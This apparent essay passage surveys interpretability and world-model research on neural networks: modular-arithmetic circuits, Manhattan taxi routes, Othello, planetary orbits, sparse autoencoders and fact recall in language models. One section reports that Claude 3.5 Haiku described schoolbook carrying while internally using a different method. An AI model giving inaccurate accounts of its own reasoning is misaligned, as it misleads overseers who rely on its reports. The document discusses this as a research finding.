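Researchers still disagree about whether these findings describe a single method. Nikankin and colleagues, who studied all four operations, regard periodic features as only part of a larger collection of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix explained addition and subtraction well but did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activations on some division, multiplication and algebra problems. They could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one, and accept that the clock might be one of several methods. The clock is therefore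 much better established in the network that Nanda and colleagues trained than in any language model.

GPT-J got about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, which someone carefully applying the schoolbook rule would not. These errors don't show whether it learned a general method, because such a method can also fail if its parts are noisy. If Claude's rough estimate for 36 + 59 had been 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 85, the same answer a person would get by forgetting to carry the 1. *Close enough?* (2026) describes similar mistakes in much longer sums. Wen and colleagues found that errors in ten-digit additions tend to be off by one, and attributed them to noise that pushes an internal carry signal across the boundary between two digits.

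### What newer studies have found

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B works out hours, days and months by adding the numbers in the ordinary way and then converting the total. For five hours after 9 o'clock, it reaches 14 first and then 2. Unlike the small network, which used a loop of 113, it does not use a 12- or 24-hour clock directly. The study traced much of the addition to 28 neurons that the model uses for all three subjects. By Freeborn's standard, this is less fractured than a separate method for each subject would be, because success with hours gives some reason to expect success with months.

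The format of the numbers also affects what a network learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models from scratch on addition. When an answer took up several tokens, the models had to compute each token as a sum that wraps round at 1,000, and they learned to represent numbers as points on circles. When the whole answer fitted into one token, several strategies worked, and the kind of representation the models learned depended on the training procedure. The points network also learned different formulas depending on how an engineer had scaled the same records.

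Networks can also learn to carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply four-digit numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The network used its activations at each space to represent the amount carried into the next digit. According to the paper, this is consistent with the heuristics found in large language models, whose training never required them to carry systematically. Nikankin and colleagues had suggested that models reading one digit at a time might calculate differently from those they studied.

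Researchers have shown in these studies that a network can learn a rule by fitting examples, and that whether it does depends on the examples, their format and the pressure to keep parameters small. They did not trace the calculations of the much larger models that now help prove new theorems, and those models may well add differently.

### The schoolbook explanation

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got that answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found that the model used the same two parallel paths as before. The reply was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but they found a rough estimate of the total instead of a carry.

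Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why a model's explanation of how it adds can differ from the method it uses. The model may have learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, whereas it had to develop its own way of doing them without writing out the steps. Training rewarded plausible explanations and correct totals, but did not require the explanations to describe the model's actual method.

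This is a problem for anyone who uses a model's explanation as evidence of how it reached an answer. It matters less for accounts such as Alison Hills's, on which understanding a subject includes being able to explain it. The reply correctly explained how to add 36 and 59 and was wrong only about how the model had just done it. Someone can understand addition without knowing how they themselves reached a particular sum.

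A correct explanation from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same explanation from a student, because a model can learn the wording of an explanation without learning to use it. A tester could check whether the model can use it by asking it to find the mistake in someone else's worked sum, or to carry in base eight. A model that gives the right points total for a hockey team with a 46-22-8 record may say that it doubled the wins and added the overtime losses. Questions about invented leagues could test whether it can use that rule, but we would have to examine its internal computations to find out whether it used the rule for this total.

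## Accurate prediction from a wrong internal model

The small network that learned to add on a clock gave the right answers by a method that matched the arithmetic. In two other well-known experiments, one with networks trained on taxi routes and one with a network trained on planetary orbits, the networks predicted almost perfectly, but researchers who tested them concluded that they had no accurate internal model of their subject. Later studies have changed what both experiments seem to show.

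### Taxi rides through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between taxi pickup and dropoff points in Manhattan. Each route listed the starting intersection, the destination, then a series of moves such as "N" or "SW". The transformers never received a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One learned from the shortest routes, and another from random walks to the destination.

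Both networks predicted a legal next move almost 100% of the time. Given a new pair of places, each produced a valid route between them 99% of the time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues argue that predicting legal moves is a weak test. They imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that ignored the board and chose a column at random would predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns rarely fill up before the end of the game.

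The researchers' own test uses two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The earlier moves no longer matter, so a network with a good map should accept the same continuations after either route. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. A perfect network would score 1. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10.

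The researchers also reconstructed a map from 6,400 of the random-walk network's routes, adding a false street only when a route wouldn't fit the real ones. The map contained streets that couldn't exist, including some labelled northwest that ran east and others that would have needed flyovers. A map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the same rate as the network's errors, was much closer to the real one.

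Finally, the researchers forced the networks to take detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal move that still left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Same-place test | Valid routes, no detours | 1% chance of a detour at each move | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 74% |
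| (The real map) | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each move had a 1% chance of a detour, which is different from closing 1% of the streets. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 moves, so roughly a third of rides would include at least one detour. About the same share of rides failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a ride fail.

### The map inside the network

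MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reported that the model gave near-perfect directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city". But the published map with impossible streets came from the network trained on random walks, which handled occasional detours well, while the collapse at 1% came from a different network.

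Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside that network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activations when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. A probe trained on the activations also predicted which intersection a legal move would lead to, and was right 89% of the time for intersections left out of its training.

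They then tested whether the network used this information. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves. With the taxi at one intersection, they edited the activations to represent the other. Over nearly 25,000 cases, the edit raised the average probability of the correct move for the other intersection from 10% to 57%. They also found activations that represented the direction of the destination. When they removed these, the network still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

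The reconstructed map may have looked so bad because the network represents thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its activation space. On an unfamiliar kind of ride, the pattern for the taxi's true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The network may then predict a move that is legal at that other intersection but not where the taxi is. Such errors aren't random, which could explain why they distorted the map more than random errors did.

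The rides used to reconstruct the map started unusually far from the destination, typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in the training data. The same-place test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and found that the network represented the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The network made its errors later, during difficult continuations.

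When the researchers strengthened the pattern for the true position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The score on the same-place test rose from 0.52 to 0.69, still well short of 1, so the edit fixed only some of the failures. On a model-based account, the network understands Manhattan's street plan fairly well. On an ability-based account, it would count as understanding less, because a driver who knows the streets but often loses track of where he is can't reliably get people home.

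In the network trained on shortest routes, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections by the same measure, and a probe for the streets was right 23.5% of the time. But the network did represent the direction of the destination. It seems to have learned enough to plan excellent routes without learning most of the map, and this was the network that failed after a single detour. Shortest routes rarely show what happens after a wrong turn, whereas random walks contain many wrong turns.

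Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. After forced moves, the network trained on championship games failed immediately, while the one trained on random games played almost perfectly. Other researchers had found an internal representation of the board in the network trained on random games.

Better training also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary training, a network scored 0.65 on the same-place test, and 85% of its routes were valid when each move had a 75% chance of a random detour. They trained another network to predict its own next activations as well as the next move, which encourages a consistent summary of the ride so far. It scored 0.71 on the same-place test, and 95% of its routes were valid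 with the same chance of detours. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes a different change to the training objective, which made networks trained on the shortest routes more robust to a 1% chance of detours.

### When the data fit more than one law

The taxi networks had different data, but a network can also learn the wrong rule from data that fit the right one perfectly, as the points network could. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives an example from physics. Suppose a planet moves in a perfect circle at a distance of 1 from its sun. Gravity, which weakens as the square of the distance, could produce this orbit. So could a spring-like force, which gets stronger with distance.

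At a distance of 2, the spring would pull with a strength of 2 and gravity with a strength of ¼. An object released from rest there would reach the centre after 1.57 units of time under the spring law and 3.14 under gravity. We can't tell the two laws apart from the circular orbit because the distance never changes, just as the number of games never changes in data from full seasons.

When several rules fit the data, which one a learner picks depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some functions rather than others from limited data. The points network's bias changed when an engineer rescaled its inputs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a trained network has learned by retraining it on many small sets of new examples and seeing what kind of function it tends to learn. They call this an inductive-bias probe, although it works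 differently from the probes that extract facts from a network's activations.

In Othello, for instance, the researchers label each board position 0 or 1 by coin toss. They retrain the network on 100 labelled sequences of moves and then use it to label new ones. They check whether it gives the same label to two sequences that lead to the same board, as it should if it bases its labels on the board. They don't check whether the labels are right, because nobody can predict the coin toss for an unseen board. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels.

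Let φ(x) be the board that a sequence x leads to, and let m(x) be the retrained network's answer. The first measure is the inductive bias towards respecting state:

R-IB = E[ 1(m(x) = m(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ].

The term 1(...) equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they don't, and E means the average over pairs of sequences and sets of labels. R-IB is therefore how often the network gives matching answers for the same board. A network could score perfectly by always answering 0, so there is a second measure, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state:

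D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m(x) = m(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ].

This measure is how often the network's answers differ when the boards differ. Two unrelated coin tosses match half the time, so the researchers rescale both measures to make 1 a perfect score and 0 the score of an uninformative network.

### Othello without the board

A transformer trained to predict Othello moves nearly always predicted legal ones, but Vafa and colleagues concluded that it didn't use the board as the basis for learning new tasks. On those tasks, it scored 0.703 for R-IB, which measures whether a model treats move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and 0.624 for D-IB, which measures whether it treats sequences that lead to different boards differently.

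Different boards that the network treated alike often had the same legal moves. In a separate test, the researchers retrained networks to output the whole board. When a network got some discs wrong, the incorrect board often had the same legal moves as the real one. Distinguishing such boards doesn't help a network trained only to predict moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network also gave similar representations to intersections with the same legal moves. But it could still tell the intersections apart, so such grouping doesn't mean that a network lacks a detailed map.

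Another experiment in the study suggests that training on Othello did help the network learn new tasks that depend on the board. The table compares the trained transformer with one of the same design that started from random parameters.

| Test after retraining | No Othello training | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answers for the same board (R-IB) | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different answers for different boards (D-IB) | 0.843 | 0.624 |
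| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edge? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Learning Othello didn't help the network on the two measures of inductive bias, but it helped a lot on the three practical questions. The coin tosses may be too harsh a test, because they give unrelated labels to boards that differ by a single disc, and a learner that understood the game might reasonably expect similar boards to have similar labels. Still, across five network designs, those with better combined scores for inductive bias also tended to do better on the practical questions.

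### Five laws of gravity

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. On new systems its predictions were almost exact, with an R² above 0.9999. (An R² of 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation.)

A physicist would calculate the next position from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers therefore retrained the network on 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities. For comparison, they trained simple models that received the quantities directly. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

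They also retrained it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes this proportional to

m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A computer then searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. For one sample of solar systems, it returned

cos(cos(2.19m₁)),

which doesn't mention distance at all. Each of five samples produced a different formula, and none resembled Newton's. When the researchers repeated the procedure with a simple model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law all five times.

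The strange formulas show that the retrained network's answers didn't follow Newton's law, but not that the network contains five laws of its own. The search always returns a formula, even if the answers it is describing are mostly error.

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues that retraining a network can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. In a repeat of the solar-system experiment, a probe that left the network unchanged predicted forces well for most planets, with correlations above 0.85, but less well for Venus and Uranus. After retraining, the predictions for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true forces, as if the Sun were pushing the planet away.

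The objection is strong if the question is what the original network contains. But Vafa and colleagues were asking how the network learns new tasks, and knowledge of forces is of little use for that if a little retraining erases it. The probe's success also needs careful interpretation, because the Sun's gravity always pulls a planet towards the Sun. Anyone who knows where the planet is can therefore work out the direction of the force without knowing how its strength depends on distance.

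### A network that computes Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the original network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol. Before training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, much as the arithmetic networks had no information that 5 comes after 4. Training only partly corrected this. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained network's representations of the bins, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A network can hardly calculate 1/r² without representing distances accurately.

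They trained new transformers on coordinates entered as ordinary numbers. Small errors built up as the network predicted one position after another, and the predicted planet sometimes fell into the sun. Adding random noise to the positions during training taught the network to correct such errors.

The last change was to the number of past positions the network could use. When it could use 100, a linear probe recovered the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, the probe recovered the force better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the 100-position network a Keplerian model, after Kepler's elliptical orbits, and the two-position network a Newtonian one.

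The reason two positions favour Newton's model is that his law determines a planet's acceleration from where it is now. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

A network that receives the current and previous positions already has the first two terms. It only lacks the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. To predict accurately from two positions, the network almost has to compute something very close to the force. This makes the result less surprising and shows how much of the solution the researchers supplied by providing both positions.

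Their data were also simpler, because all their planets orbited stars of the same mass, whereas the stars in the original study ranged from half to five times the Sun's mass. When the star's mass is unknown, two positions don't determine how sharply the planet will turn. A network would need at least a third position to calculate how strongly the star pulls.

The Keplerian network made better predictions than the Newtonian one, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise, but it represented the cause of the motion less accurately. This result counts against Ilya Sutskever's earlier argument that predicting well means understanding the reality that produces the data. The network's inaccuracy about the cause would not have increased its error on the training data. The original study's simulated planets didn't affect each other, and according to the appendix of Vafa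 and colleagues, the positions came from solving Kepler's equation, which locates a planet on its ellipse at a given time without calculating any force.

### Small networks and large ones

These replies make it hard to blame the failures on neural networks as such. Transformers recovered most of the street map when trained on random walks, and represented gravitational force when given suitable inputs. IAIFI, an American AI and physics research institute, describes a transformer trained on oscillating systems that used the matrix exponential, a standard mathematical method, to get from one state to the next. When researchers edited the corresponding activations, the transformer's predictions changed in the direction the formula required.

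The replies do not show that networks will find the right model on their own. Liu and colleagues knew from Newton's law that two positions should be enough and that force was the quantity to look for. Someone studying an unknown system would know neither. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem of not knowing which quantity to look for.

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa explains that the orbit study tested whether AI models had so far progressed from making good predictions to forming world models, not whether they ever could.

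The evidence on large language models is thinner. In the taxi study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about where three people were sitting, but scored only 0.21 on a version of the same-place test. When two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often accepted a further statement after one set but not the other. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining forces. They didn't tell the models that these numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, and the formula search didn't find Newton's law from any of the three models' answers.

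That experiment covered only five solar systems and three models that their makers have since replaced. It also tested something different from the main study, because a language model can learn Newton's law from textbooks, so a failure may mean that it didn't recognise that the law applied. *NewtonBench* (2025) tests discovery more directly. It alters known physical laws so that models can't recall them, and lets the models run simulated experiments. It reports that 11 language models showed a "clear but fragile" ability to find the laws across 324 tasks.

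### Whether Kepler understood orbits

If a network fails to understand orbits because it lacks Newton's law, then Kepler didn't understand them either. That seems too harsh. Kepler knew the shape of the planets' paths, where the Sun lies within them and how a planet's speed changes along the way. His third law also answers some questions about planets that don't exist. If T is a planet's period in years and a is its average distance from the Sun, measured in multiples of the Earth's, then

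T² = a³.

A planet four times as far away as the Earth would take eight years to complete an orbit.

Kepler couldn't have used his laws to predict how long a planet would take to orbit a star twice as heavy as the Sun. Newton's theory gives T² = a³/M for a light planet, where M is the mass of the star in multiples of the Sun's. Kepler's version leaves out M because every planet he studied orbited the same star, for which M is 1. The full-season hockey formula has a similar fault because it fixes the number of games at 82. Newton's theory also covers falling objects and explains how planets disturb each other's orbits.

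The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* distinguishes predicting what happens from explaining why. Kepler predicted the planets' paths but never found a satisfying reason for them. Newton's theory has a similar limit, since it gives the strength of the attraction between masses but not its cause. If understanding required a deeper explanation, Newton would not have understood orbits either. It is more useful to say that Kepler understood the shapes and timing of orbits around the Sun, and that Newton understood these and much else.

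If understanding comes in degrees, a network with an accurate Keplerian model deserves similar credit. The network in the original orbit study may not, because Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in networks they had redesigned. The original network represented space in a distorted way, so it is doubtful that it also represented the ellipses.

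## What large language models store about people, places and sports

The taxi, orbit and Othello networks each had one subject, so researchers knew what to look for inside them. A large language model has learned something about almost everything people write about, and nobody can train a separate probe for every person, place and rule. So researchers also search its activations for recurring patterns without deciding in advance what the patterns represent.

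### More features than neurons

Single neurons rarely correspond to single things, because a layer has far fewer neurons than the model has things to represent. Beckmann and Queloz describe the leading explanation of how a layer can represent more things than it has neurons, called superposition. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with N neurons could hold only N features. A model can represent more features by letting their directions overlap.

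Two neurons can hold features for hockey, baseball and basketball if the three directions are 120 degrees apart. When only hockey is active, at a strength of 1, the reading is 1 in the hockey direction and −0.5 in each of the others, and a ReLU replaces the negative readings with zero. If a text mentions hockey and baseball together, the reading for each is only 0.5. If it mentions all three sports, all three readings are zero. Storing more features than neurons in this way, called superposition, therefore works only when few of the overlapping features are active at once. This is usually true of text, since most passages cover only a few subjects.

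A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the overlapping features. From a layer's activations x, it calculates a strength for each feature on a very long list:

f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i).

It then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions d_i in those strengths:

x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

Training adjusts w, b, c and d to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + ...).

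The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the use of features, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each set of activations from only a few features. Without this penalty, it could copy the activations. The penalty also distorts the measured strength of features. If a feature has true strength s, and its direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, the loss is lowest when the autoencoder gives it a strength of only s − λ/2. When s is below λ/2, the autoencoder misses the feature altogether.

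The autoencoder doesn't label its features, so researchers have to work out what each one represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

### The Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest of their three autoencoders had about 34 million features, but 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

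According to Anthropic, one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many forms, including discussions of it in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text.

Templeton and colleagues tested whether the feature was specific to this bridge or responded to bridges or landmarks in general. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about 1,000 examples on how well they fitted the proposed label. Nearly all the examples that activated the feature most strongly referred to the bridge. Those that activated it more weakly included references to similar bridges, monuments and other tourist attractions.

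*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the Golden Gate Bridge feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. This can be true even if its strong activations are about the bridge, provided that weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" would then describe the feature well only when it is strongly active.

The researchers also fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum to test whether it affects the model's output. The model then claimed to be the bridge, and Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes how the model's replies came to focus on the bridge. The feature can therefore control what the model writes, but this is weaker evidence about its ordinary role, because the feature never reaches such a high value in normal use. The Othello edits were more informative because researchers could predict which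 moves should become legal.

### A hockey feature in GPT-2

Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, lists one for hockey in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller and older language model. It is active on about 7 in every 100,000 tokens. One automatic label describes it as "references to hockey", and another as mentions of various sports with a strong focus on hockey. When active, it raises the scores of these words as possible next tokens:

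| Word | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| hockey | 3.75 |
| NHL | 2.17 |
| rink | 2.00 |
| puck | 1.98 |
| skating | 2.02 |
| basketball | 2.14 |
| baseball | 1.91 |
| soccer | 1.98 |

The feature raises the score for "soccer" exactly as much as the score for "puck", so these scores don't distinguish part of hockey from another sport.

The feature also comes from the activations that enter GPT-2's first layer. At that point, the model has only looked up a list of numbers for the current token and added numbers for its position. It hasn't used any other word in the text, so the feature can't distinguish the Los Angeles Kings from monarchs. GPT-2 uses the same table of numbers to read tokens and to predict them, so the scores largely show which words have numbers similar to those for "hockey".

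This is a reasonable starting point for a concept of hockey, but it includes nothing about penalties, teams playing with more or fewer skaters, or how points are awarded. Later layers of GPT-2 may represent some of these, but researchers would have to find the relevant features and show how the model connects them before crediting it with that knowledge.

### Which sport an athlete plays

In *Fact Finding* (2023), a Google DeepMind team tried to trace the connection between athletes and their sports through Pythia-2.8B, an open language model. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model should predict "basketball". The team used about 1,500 athletes who played basketball, baseball or American football.

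The model recalls the sport in three stages:

- In its first two layers, attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between words, brings "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The activations there are then roughly the sum of one list of numbers for each name.
- The next five layers turn this sum into activations from which a linear probe can read the sport.
- Later, attention at the word "of" picks up the sport from the position of "Jordan" and makes "basketball" more likely.

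The five layers in the middle have to respond to the combination of first name and surname, rather than add up evidence from each. Suppose every name had a basketball score, and the model answered "basketball" whenever a first name and surname together scored more than some threshold t. If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both passed, their four names would total more than 2t. Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are made up of the same four names, so at least one of them would pass too. A single neuron could detect a combination by computing max(0, M + J − 1), where M is 1 if the first name is Michael, J is 1 if the surname is Jordan, and each is 0 otherwise. Its output is 1 only if both names are present.

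The team therefore began with the idea that many such neurons each recognise certain full names and immediately output everything the model knows about those people, but found evidence against this. Cutting the connections between the five layers made the model's predictions worse, so later layers must use the output of earlier ones. The neurons that fed most directly into the answer typically did only about 23% of the combining.

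The idea also implied that the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The team found nine facts the model knew about Michael Jordan and switched off neurons one at a time. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The only pair with moderate overlap was the year he joined the NBA and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both answers are years.

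Next, the team considered whether early layers give each full name an arbitrary code, unrelated to the codes for similar names, which later layers look up. The pure form of this idea also failed. Arbitrary codes would carry no information about sport, but a probe could partly read the sport in the early layers, and its accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer. The early layers also produced larger outputs for names the model had learned than for other names. However, they went 60% to 70% of the way towards making a full name's code independent of its parts, so a mixed version of the idea may be right, though the team found that version very hard to test.

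One neuron was easier to describe because it tended to be more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

### Why nobody found simpler steps

The Google DeepMind team thought it had mostly failed to explain the lookup, possibly because there may be little to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone predict that George Brett plays baseball. Researchers can study a network that follows a general method by looking for the intermediate results it has to calculate, such as the angles in the modular addition network, but a table of unrelated facts doesn't need intermediate results.

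The compression argument leads to the same expectation. No short rule gives an athlete's sport from a name, so a network, like a person, has to store the pairs more or less one by one. The failure to find a method in Pythia is therefore poor evidence that it lacks understanding, since there was no method to learn.

The nine facts about Michael Jordan are more relevant. His sport, his league and the year he entered it are connected, but the model seems to look them up largely through different neurons, like separate entries filed under one name. But the evidence comes from one athlete, and removing neurons one at a time can miss groups that compensate for each other. The separate lookups also add their results to the same activations, where later layers can use them together.

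### From Dallas to Austin

Other experiments found that models do connect facts. A model could answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by having memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found the two-step route in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for Texas became active although Texas was not named in the question. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is a more demanding test than amplifying the bridge feature, because the edit had to produce one particular new answer. The researchers also found a weaker direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the chain and the memorised association.

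*ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from a different company. Researchers had interpreted both circuits by hand. *ADAG* automates this by grouping parts of a model by what activates them and what they affect, then having a language model describe each group. If these descriptions prove reliable, researchers could check many more facts than they can by hand.

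The two-step route is good evidence of linked knowledge because the model can reuse each link. If it links 20 cities to Texas, it needs only one link from Texas to Austin to give the state capital for all of them. A model with only direct associations would need 20 separate entries, all of which would be wrong if Texas moved its capital. A similar test could use prompts about which conference a hockey player's team belongs to. Editing the feature for the team should then change the model's answers about the team's conference, home arena and division rivals.

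Lindsey and colleagues also found that features that lead Claude to say it doesn't know an answer are active by default, and that features for familiar names suppress them. Claude correctly answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball and declined to say which sport the invented Michael Batkin plays. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Claude said that Batkin plays chess. Recognising a name and knowing the fact are therefore partly separate in the model. If a hockey player's name is familiar but his junior team is not, the model may confidently make one up.

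### Facts that run in one direction

A language model can also learn a fact in only one direction. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues trained language models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give his name than a random one. The researchers called this the reversal curse. They also found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

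Beckmann and Queloz's account of how models store facts suggests why this happens. They describe weights that turn one feature's direction into another's, such as the Golden Gate Bridge into San Francisco. Suppose that a is the direction for Hawthorne and b the direction for his composition, both of length 1 and at right angles. The weights

W = baᵀ

turn a into b, because Wa = b(aᵀa) = b. Applied to b, they give Wb = b(aᵀb) = 0. To get from the composition back to Hawthorne, the model needs the separate weights abᵀ. Training on sentences that always name Hawthorne first gives it little reason to learn them.

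The models could reverse a statement when it appeared in the prompt, so they could work out what it implied. But they had not stored the fact in a form they could recall in either direction. On this point the evidence favours separate entries, although people also find some things, such as the alphabet, harder to recall backwards.

These figures describe older models and don't show how often current ones fail. Asking a new model about the same celebrities wouldn't settle this, because people have discussed the best-known examples online in both directions. A model that reasons in writing before it answers might also avoid the problem by listing likely people and recalling the facts about each. A fair test would use newly invented facts, give them in only one order during training, and require an immediate answer.

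### Several mechanisms for one answer

Claude uses more than one mechanism even to recall Michael Jordan's sport. Beckmann and Queloz describe one pathway that responds to "plays" and "sport" and makes all sports more likely, including football. Another responds to Jordan's name and makes "basketball" more likely and other sports less likely. In other cases, a crude mechanism can override a sound one, as when the plausibility of an argument's content outweighed a logical circuit.

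Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare this to a jury that works in relays. Each morning, new jurors read their predecessors' notes and add their own. Some are experts, while others count how often a name appears in the evidence. Nobody presides, but the jury still has to return one verdict. If some jurors were absent, others would do their work.

They argue that this undermines the inference from one ability to another, which the bar exam example already called into question. A language model may use different mechanisms to explain the offside rule and to rule on a particular play. It may answer well because many crude mechanisms happen to agree, or answer badly even though it has a sound mechanism, because the others outweigh it.

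One objection is that human brains also run many processes at once. Queloz and Beckmann agree that they do, but reply that the inference works well enough for people in practice, whatever the brain is like inside. They also disagree with Freeborn's calling such understanding "fractured", because having several mechanisms isn't always a defect. Quick heuristics save computation, and duplicate routes can keep an answer correct when one fails.

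On one view, a model understands something to the extent that it has sound circuits for it, uses them in the right cases, and lets them control the output. To understand the NHL standings, for example, a model needs a circuit that computes a team's points as 2W + O, where W is wins and O is overtime losses. It also has to use that circuit when a question describes the record in unfamiliar words, and to give the circuit's result rather than a total remembered from a similar season.

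Queloz and Beckmann think users can't avoid this question by talking only about statistics. A doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis has to know whether its pattern matching follows the causes of the disease or surface cues. On their account, that already means asking whether the model understands. A sceptic who thinks understanding requires experience could accept the distinction but still object to calling reliable circuits "understanding".

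### What extracted features leave out

Researchers need an accurate picture of the model's contents to check these conditions, and sparse autoencoders give an incomplete one. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the middle layer's activations. The missing variation might be unimportant or essential to the model's ability, so the figure doesn't show how much of that ability they preserved. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that their set of features is incomplete and that they lack rigorous ways to check whether it faithfully captures the model's calculations.

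A more direct test is to replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and see how well the model still predicts text. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimates that this usually reduces a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate extrapolates from how loss normally falls as computing power increases. The damage can look small in ordinary loss figures, because lowering the loss takes more computing power the lower it already is. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Replacing several layers at once, as studies of whole circuits may require, could do more damage.

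Autoencoders can also find features that look meaningful but aren't. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders found interpretable features even in transformers with random parameters. A convincing label therefore doesn't show that a feature is meaningful, and researchers also need interventions like the one that changed Texas to California. The method also assumes that models store what matters as directions. A commenter on *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* thinks it is wishful to assume that anything stored in another form is unimportant.

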